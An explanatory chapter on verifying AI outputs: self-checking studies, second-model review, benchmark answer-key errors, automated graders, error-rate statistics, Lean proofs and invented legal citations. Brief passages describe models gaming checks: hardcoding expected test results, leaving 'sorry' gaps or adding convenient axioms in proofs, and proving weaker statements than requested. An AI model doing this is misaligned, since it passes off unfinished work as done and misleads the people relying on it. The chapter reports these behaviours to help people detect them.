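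A model's check of its own work is more informative when it finds an error than when it finds none. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their own work more than 99% of the time, and when a check pointed to an error, there was one about 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

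### How different a second model has to be

A user can also reduce the influence of the original conversation by showing only the finished work to the same model in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) compared this with review by other models. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not review them significantly better than a new session of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

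Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Together, one review by each caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews are incomplete, and the study excluded one set because its origin was uncertain.

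This experiment is weaker evidence against using a different model than it looks, because the errors were planted rather than Claude's own. A test on planted errors can't detect a model's leniency towards its own mistakes, which is the main reason to use a different model.

A checker from a different developer is not necessarily independent, though. Song Tae-Eun cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more similar errors. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about share prices. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% correctly, but both failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. The advantage of using a checker from another model family may therefore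 shrink as models improve.

### Training a model to answer or to check

If answering and checking were the same skill, training a model in one should improve the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One version received a reward for each right answer. The other received a reward only for judging its own solutions correctly, and half of the solutions it judged were right. Both trained for the same number of steps.

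Training the smallest model to answer problems did not make it better at checking its own answers, even on the problems it had trained on. Training it to check improved both its answering and its self-checking. Chen and colleagues then tested all three model sizes on new problems and on judging another model's solutions.

| Parameters | Answers right, trained to answer | Answers right, trained to check | Verdicts right, before training | Verdicts right, trained to answer | Verdicts right, trained to check |
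|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check answered about as well as those trained to answer. They also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think these models notice their mistakes sooner. To test this, they gave the models partly finished solutions with errors inserted, and the version trained to check recovered from the errors more often. Chen and colleagues also cite work finding that most of the checking in reasoning models' outputs has little effect on the final answer. That counts against the idea that these models gain nothing from a separate check because they have already checked their work properly.

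The largest model is an exception to the general finding. Training it to answer improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training it to check did. The evidence covers only three model sizes from one family and only mathematics problems, so it is impossible to tell whether this is noise or whether the two skills start to develop together in larger models.

### Recognising facts

Models gain little from checking their own answers to questions of factual recall. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on trivia, the models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly, and self-checking added less than one percentage point at any size. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains from checking in mathematics and logic than in tests of knowledge. But checking doesn't always help, even when the rules for it are easy. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, self-checking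 raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller models gained almost nothing because they could not apply the rules reliably.

Davidson and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about facts. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained only statements. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. After further training on unrelated facts, they soon lost much of their ability to supply the original ones, but their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

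The same difference appears in a commercial model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 answered correctly about half the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 accepts only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

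The results are consistent because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made theirs up, whereas the model itself produced the ones in the trivia test. A model can often help someone check a figure they found elsewhere, but asking it again about a figure it supplied adds little.

Models also have trouble checking facts that change. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on new versions, for example with a different cure for the disease. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one. When asked to check a proposed cure, they confirmed both the new one and the old one, because the training text contained no statement that the old one was wrong. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this problem with the weekly American music chart. When checking which song held a given position in a given week,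 they were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later.

Company filings contain many facts of this kind. If a company restates its revenue, a model that has learned both figures might answer with the restated one but still approve an answer that uses the original. Even a model that answers such questions well is therefore a poor choice for checking answers to them from memory.

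### Choosing a model as a checker

Using the largest available model as a checker is sometimes a waste of money. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, as checkers of mathematics answers. GPT-4o helped only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the model generating the answers was strong. In these cases both checkers were of limited use, with gains of about ten points at most. On easy problems both already accepted nearly all the right answers, and on hard ones neither could tell right from wrong well enough.

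A strong checker helps more when the generator is weak. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion version. When GPT-4o checked the answers of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. This reduction was unusually large. For most pairs of models, checking closed 30–50% of the gap.

Better instructions can sometimes replace a larger model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs that human experts had graded. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, against 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the large ones, but they accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average. Sometimes a small model repeated the flawed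 step and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

Naik and colleagues made use of the tendency to fill gaps. In one of their instructions, they told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They combined specialised checks like this with repeated general ones, running 12 checks per proof, and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, above the frontier models' scores. However, running the small model 12 times per proof may not have been cheaper.

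Stricter instructions can make a model worse at checking. An instruction that required a step-by-step review lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. A user who looked only at how many errors the model caught would have counted this as an improvement.

For the filings assistant, a sensible first candidate for the checker is a model from another family that is at least good enough to answer the questions itself. The assistant's owner should test the checker on answers the assistant has actually given, including wrong ones, and compare its verdicts with the filings. A published score is a poor substitute because the false-positive rate depends heavily on which model made the errors. For the same reason, the owner has to repeat the test after switching to a stronger generator, and the test will then be harder to do well because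 there will be fewer errors to test on. An assistant that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors in 200 answers, too few to distinguish reliably between a checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and one that accepts 60%.

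## Defining a correct answer and measuring the error rate

The figure of 800 right answers in 1,000 comes from someone marking the answers. If the marker used a vague rule, or the questions were unlike the ones users ask, the figure is wrong, and so is any precision or verifier gain calculated from it.

### Writing the criterion and marking the answers

Suppose a company reported revenue of $4.31 billion for 2024 and restated it a year later as $4.18 billion. The filings assistant answers "about $4.2 billion". An investor who wants the latest figure would accept this, but a lawyer who wants to know what the company originally told shareholders would not. Evaluators have to settle such cases before they start marking, by writing a correctness criterion, the rule that defines a right output for a given use. For the investor, it might require the most recent restated figure for the year in the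 question, to within 0.5%. It should also cover how to mark partial answers and refusals.

Some questions leave out information the marker needs. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but doesn't say which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Filings have similar ambiguities, such as a table in thousands of dollars next to one in millions.

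The questions should be a random sample of those that users actually ask, because questions invented by a developer are often clearer and easier. But a random sample may contain too few questions of a rare kind. If 5% of questions concern pensions, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten. The evaluator can mark the answers to another 100 pension questions, as long as pensions still count for only 5% of the overall error rate.

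Two people should then mark every answer without seeing each other's marks. Suppose each of them marks 160 of the 200 answers as right, and they agree on 184, or 92%. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each marked 80% of answers as right at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

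Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If they agree on 92% of marks and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between two of its authors, who marked answers to legal questions with the official answers and the relevant documents in front of them. A low kappa often means that the criterion is unclear. Two people can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they relied on the same faulty database.

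The two markers disagree about 16 answers, so the assistant's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 84%. A third person can settle these disagreements by checking the filings. If several have the same cause, the evaluator should amend the criterion and re-mark every answer it affects.

Part of the question set should stay hidden from the people who build the assistant. Each time they read its failures and adjust its instructions, its score on the questions they have seen rises, partly because the new instructions suit those questions in particular. Its score on the hidden questions is not inflated in this way.

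### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key, meaning the answers taken as correct when outputs are marked, can contain errors even after experts have reviewed it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault that it must fix. Hidden tests check the fix, so they serve as the answer key. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three engineers reviewed each one.

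By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at about 81%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These faulty problems, about 82 in total, made up 16% of the whole set, while the best model was failing about 19%.

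The most common fault was a test that rejected working solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the tests checked for fixes to three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

Some models passed faulty problems because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, such as the name of a parameter that the tests required. An evaluator can reduce this risk for the filings assistant by testing it on filings published after its model was trained.

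OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient. Lenient tests let incomplete fixes pass, so errors in an answer key can raise a score as well as lower it.

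Experts also make mistakes in their own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and no other agent solved the one it failed. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, GPT-6 Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

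Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six sets of physics problems and attributed 194 to the questions or the answer key, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. However, the higher score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained.

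Audits like these tend to look for errors in only one direction. On four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. This can find correct answers that don't match the key, but not wrong answers that do, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. An evaluator should also re-mark a random sample of the answers that passed.

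Errors in the key matter more as a model improves. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions, so that right answers to them count as wrong, and that no wrong answer happens to match the key. Out of 1,000 answers:

| True accuracy | Wrong answers | Right answers marked wrong | Share of apparent errors caused by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 7% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
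| 99% | 10 | 20 | 66% |

If an answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, even a perfect model would score only 98%. A model that improved from 98% to 99% accuracy would halve its errors, but its measured error rate would fall by only a quarter, from about 4% to 3%. Before comparing two very accurate systems, an evaluator should therefore check every answer marked wrong against the source.

### How many answers to mark

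If 160 of 200 sampled answers are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. For a share p of n independent answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. Here the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Halving its width takes four times as many answers, so 800 marked answers would give plus or minus 2.8 points.

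This formula is useless when a sample contains no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. A different calculation works. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper bound on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so if n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate e is about 3/n. An evaluator who finds no errors in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 answers with no errors. The rule assumes that the marker notices every error. If the marker misses 30% of errors at random and finds none in 300 answers, the bound is about 1.4%.

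Questions that share a source are not independent. If the assistant misreads the units of a table, it may get every question about that table wrong. In TheoPhysEval, for example, the agent GLM solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues trace the difference largely to one sign error that spread through a series of linked problems.

A standard formula shows how much such clusters widen the interval. With k questions about each filing, and a correlation r between the results for questions about the same filing, the variance grows by a factor of:

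1 + (k − 1) × r

Suppose the 200 questions cover 20 filings, with ten questions each, and r is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the sample is only as informative as 71 independent questions, and the interval widens from 5.5 points either way to 9.3. The effect on the 3/n rule can be even larger. If 300 correct answers cover 30 filings, and the answers about each filing are always either all right or all wrong, the sample contains only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. For a given number of questions, it is usually better to cover more filings with fewer questions each.

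### Automated graders

If two people each mark the same 200 answers at three minutes per answer, they spend 20 hours in total. Many developers therefore use an automated grader, a model that marks many outputs to estimate an error rate. A checker has to be right about each answer it accepts, but a grader that makes mistakes can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it makes them.

Some of these mistakes are systematic. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites studies in which graders favoured their own answers or answers in certain positions in a list, and gave different marks on repeated runs. Averaging several graders' marks reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that all the graders make.

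Graders also have trouble with questions they can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that a grader's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself. A grader may therefore be least reliable on the hard questions where an evaluator most needs to find errors.

Giving a grader the reference answer makes it much more accurate when a question has only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader marking 500 answers had a balanced accuracy of 64.5% with nothing to compare them with, 85.2% with relevant background information, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead. Part of the last improvement was easy to achieve because a correct answer usually repeats the reference.

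A reference summary did not help the grader judge summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 56.5% without a reference, 55.2% with one, and 76.9% with the original article. A good summary may include different facts from the reference, and the grader tended to treat these differences as errors. For the filings assistant, a reference answer is suitable for checking a revenue figure, but the grader needs the filing itself to check a summary of a company's risks.

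The reference answer also has to be right. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five language models as graders on British school exam and textbook questions. With the official solutions, GPT-5.2's average marking error fell from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%, and the other four models also improved. Human markers had an average error of 5.1%. False solutions made the models' marks significantly less accurate. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines another problem, which is that graders may rely on what they learned in training instead of the reference. For example, a grader that learned a company's original revenue in training might reject the restated figure even though it matches the reference.

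Programs that mark by fixed rules have different weaknesses. One program in the physics audit gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by adding values to their problems so that nearly every answer was a number a program could compare.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the filings assistant's checker also serves as its grader. It accepts 780 of the 1,000 answers, which suggests an accuracy of 78%, but the true figure is 80%. The share it accepts, g, includes both right and wrong answers. With a for true accuracy:

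g = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (g − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the filings assistant, this is (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders and uses the same two rates in its example. With these rates, the uncorrected score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. At exactly 75%, the grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Uncorrected scores also make improvements look smaller. If the assistant's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, its score would rise only from 78% to 84%.

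The bias can be large even when a grader usually agrees with human markers. In *Beyond Case Law*, the two agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. But the grader accepted 62.1% of the answers, while the human markers accepted 72.0%, because the grader often rejected answers that were correct but not very specific. Its true-positive rate was 85% and its false-positive rate was 3%, so nearly all its mistakes lowered the score.

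The evaluator has to estimate the two rates from answers that people have marked, and this adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of answers the grader marks, and let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong answers in a separate sample that people have marked. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy as:

[g(1 − g)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/W] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

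Suppose people mark 200 answers, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong, and the grader marks another 1,000. The 95% intervals around the estimate of 80% are:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| People's marks on 200 answers, without the grader | ±5.5 points |
| Grader's marks on 1,000 answers, if both rates were known exactly | ±4.3 points |
| Grader's marks on 1,000 answers, with rates estimated from the 200 | ±8.9 points |
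| Grader's marks on unlimited answers, with rates estimated from the 200 | ±7.8 points |

In this case the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader and use the 200 human marks directly, because even an unlimited number of grader marks wouldn't make up for the uncertainty in the two rates. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be for the correction to give the narrower interval. With large samples, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to recognise at least 85% of each when true accuracy is 50%, and about 89% when true accuracy is 80%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

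Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the estimate based on human marks and uses the grader only to adjust it. Suppose the grader accepts 78% of the 1,000 answers but only 76% of the 200 that people marked. The 200 were probably a little harder than usual, so the evaluator raises the human estimate by a fraction of the two-point difference. This fraction should be smaller when the grader is weaker. In the running example, the fraction is about 0.56, which would raise an estimate of 80% to 81.1%. The interval is about 4.7 points either way, narrower than with the human marks alone.

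The correction formula is more useful when the human marks are old. If the grader accepts only 72% of answers six months later, the formula gives an accuracy of 70% without any new human marking. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate stays unbiased when the assistant's accuracy changes, as long as the grader's two rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because it assumes that the marked answers resemble the new ones.

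### When the correction breaks down

The grader's rates may well change if the assistant gets a new model. In the earlier example, the stronger assistant was right 95% of the time, and the checker accepted 60% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% for the weaker assistant. If that checker were used as the grader, it would accept 88.5% of all the stronger assistant's answers. Correcting that figure with the old rates would give an estimated accuracy of 97.5%, so the assistant would seem to make half as many errors as it does.

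The formula is also unstable when the grader accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. It divides by the difference between the two rates, so any error in g or in the rates has a larger effect on the estimate as that difference shrinks. An error of one percentage point in g changes the estimate by 1.7 points when the difference is 0.6, and by 10 points when it is 0.1. If the two rates are equal, the grader's marks contain no information about accuracy. An estimate above 100% or below zero can be a sign that the rates are wrong.

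*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with both problems. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The gap between the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The grader's uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction therefore increased the error, and its interval excluded the true difference.

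Using separate grader rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting both of the grader's rates with their intervals, separately for each model, and making weaker claims when the two rates are close together or when they differ between models.

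The rates can also vary between kinds of question for a single model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that estimates the rates separately for different groups of outputs. If the filings assistant's grader marks revenue figures well but pension obligations poorly, a single pair of rates will produce a wrong accuracy estimate once users ask more about pensions.

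## Checking outputs by the standards of their field

An answer key covers only questions that someone has already answered. A user with a new question has to test the answer another way, and most fields have methods for this. Accountants compare totals, chemists count the atoms on each side of an equation, and programmers run the code. A domain check is a test like these, which uses the rules, tools or sources of the field.

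Before calculators, bookkeepers checked multiplication by casting out nines. They added up the digits of each number, then the digits of that sum, until a single digit remained. In 89 × 97 = 8,633, the factors reduce to 8 and 7. Their product, 56, reduces to 2, and so does 8,633, so the answer passes. A pass shows only that the answer leaves the right remainder when divided by nine. About one in nine random errors goes undetected, as does any swap of two digits in the correct answer, such as 8,363.

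The check also gets weaker if the generator can try again. If it submits ten random wrong products, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes (1 − (8/9)¹⁰).

For any domain check, it is worth asking what a pass shows, which errors still get through, what resources the check requires, and whether the generator can pass without being right. The last answer can change over time because developers often train models against a check, and training reinforces whatever passes, including wrong outputs.

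### Formal proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if someone writes the proof in a language it can process. Lean is both such a language and the software that checks the proofs. It treats a statement as a type, much as programmers treat "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to work out the object's type and compares that type with the statement.

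Readers have to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, but not the person or model that wrote it. Programmers have also written independent kernels that can check the same proofs again. A model that can't finish a proof may leave a gap, which Lean allows if the writer marks it with the word "sorry", or add a convenient axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. One command reveals both problems by listing every axiom a proof depends on.

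In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that experts had missed in years of reading.

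The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If the author forgets the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. No proof of it will pass, so someone will probably notice the mistake. But if the author writes "for some n" instead of "for any n", the statement becomes much easier to prove. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the kernel would accept his argument as a complete proof.

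Lean's conventions can also mislead. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If someone enters a company's revenue and costs as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that revenue minus costs is never below zero, which seems to show that no company ever makes a loss.

A mathematician can compare the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the intended one in a minute, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups takes much longer, because it names 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and the reader has to check the definition of each. If the definition of one family accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Checking the definitions is still far less work than checking the 15,000-page proof.

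A model that writes both the statement and the proof can give a valid proof of something weaker than the user wanted. The user should therefore write the statement, or at least have someone other than the model compare it with the request. This also applies to proofs about software. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

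### Code that passes its tests

Most software projects rely on tests rather than proofs. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that recognises leap years and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000. Code that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but gets 2100 wrong. Adding a test for 2100 would catch this error. But if the model has access to the tests, it can write code that checks for those years and returns the expected results, so evaluators keep some tests hidden.

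Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly see is working. A visitor can't see whether the site stores passwords unencrypted, or whether its code repeats the same calculation in forty places that will all have to be changed together. Because of problems like these, a maintainer, who decides what goes into a project, may refuse a change that passes every test, even if the tests have none of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

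The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a model's code, meaning add it to the project. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this is now the question, since models have already shown they can write correct code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which an agent receives a copy of a public project and must fix one reported issue on its own. The grading combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by maintainers. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, avoids breaking anything that used to work, builds cleanly in good style, and follows the project's conventions.

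Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score combines different kinds of failure, so a team can't use it to work out how much of the code that passes the team's own tests would be unacceptable. The team can estimate that by asking a maintainer to review a random sample of the changes that passed.

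A maintainer's list of requirements, like the lawyer's list of lease clauses, helps only with the task it was written for. In everyday work each task is new, so the maintainer has to read the change.

### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

A model can invent a source or cite a real one for something it doesn't contain. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures the two faults separately. The benchmark's 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. In each conversation, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

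Outside coding, an automated grader samples up to five claims from each response. It searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the most relevant pages and PDF files. It then judges separately whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. In one example, a response cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time.

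To test the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours marking more than 120 claims from ten responses. The grader's verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on existence and 87.9% of the time on support. For an older grader that uses only the short extracts shown in search results, the figures were 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on only 92.5% of verdicts about support, so some of the grader's apparent mistakes may be cases on which careful readers differ.

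Both models in the table below invented far fewer sources when they could search the web. The figures are for the research questions and show the share of claims that failed each test.

| Model | Source test | Support test | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
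| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

When the models had web search, checking only that the sources exist would have caught about 12% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims and 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Among the claims that passed this check, about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's were still unsupported. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because they appear all over the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

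Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. But on legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). Newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as hallucinated, so they don't measure the share of claims that are false. That standard is reasonable for a lawyer who has to cite the case but too strict for someone who only wants the fact. Checking early in a conversation also helps, because between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response came up again in later responses.

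For coding, the grader looked for packages and functions that don't exist. Models invented function calls more often than packages, much as they got the content of papers wrong more often than the titles. Running the code exposes most of these errors immediately. An invented package name can be more dangerous, because an attacker who notices that models keep suggesting it can publish malicious code under that name. The installation will then succeed.

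### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023. A copy of the source is a good check only if it comes from somewhere the generator can't write to, such as the court's own records.

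The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 legal decisions by 17 May 2026. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The number of affected filings must be higher, because the database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the judge didn't discuss.

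Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025, so it doubled in less than five months. U.S. decisions involving a lawyer, rather than someone representing themselves, rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts another 361 in the database for 2026 up to early October. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully.

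Pfefferkorn explains that the database separates invented cases, real cases that a filing misquotes or misrepresents, and cases that a later court has overturned. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Looking up the case names would have exposed only the invented cases.

Some courts now require lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a rule under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". If "accurately cited" covers only the name, volume and page, a lawyer could comply with the rule and still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument. Legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering can make the same mistake. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated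 at rates of 17–33%.

### Numbers that have to agree

A program can often test a figure without knowing the right answer, because the figure has to agree with others. On a balance sheet, a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity. If the filings assistant reports assets of $9.2 billion, liabilities of $5.9 billion and equity of $3.1 billion, at least one must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The check also won't catch the error if the assistant takes all three figures from the same wrong year, because they will still add up.

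Recalculation is another quick check. If the assistant reports that revenue grew by 12%, from $4.18 billion to $4.68 billion, a program can immediately confirm the percentage, but not whether the two revenue figures are correct. Comparing revenue with the previous year's will also catch most confusions between thousands and millions, because a company's revenue rarely changes a thousandfold in a year.

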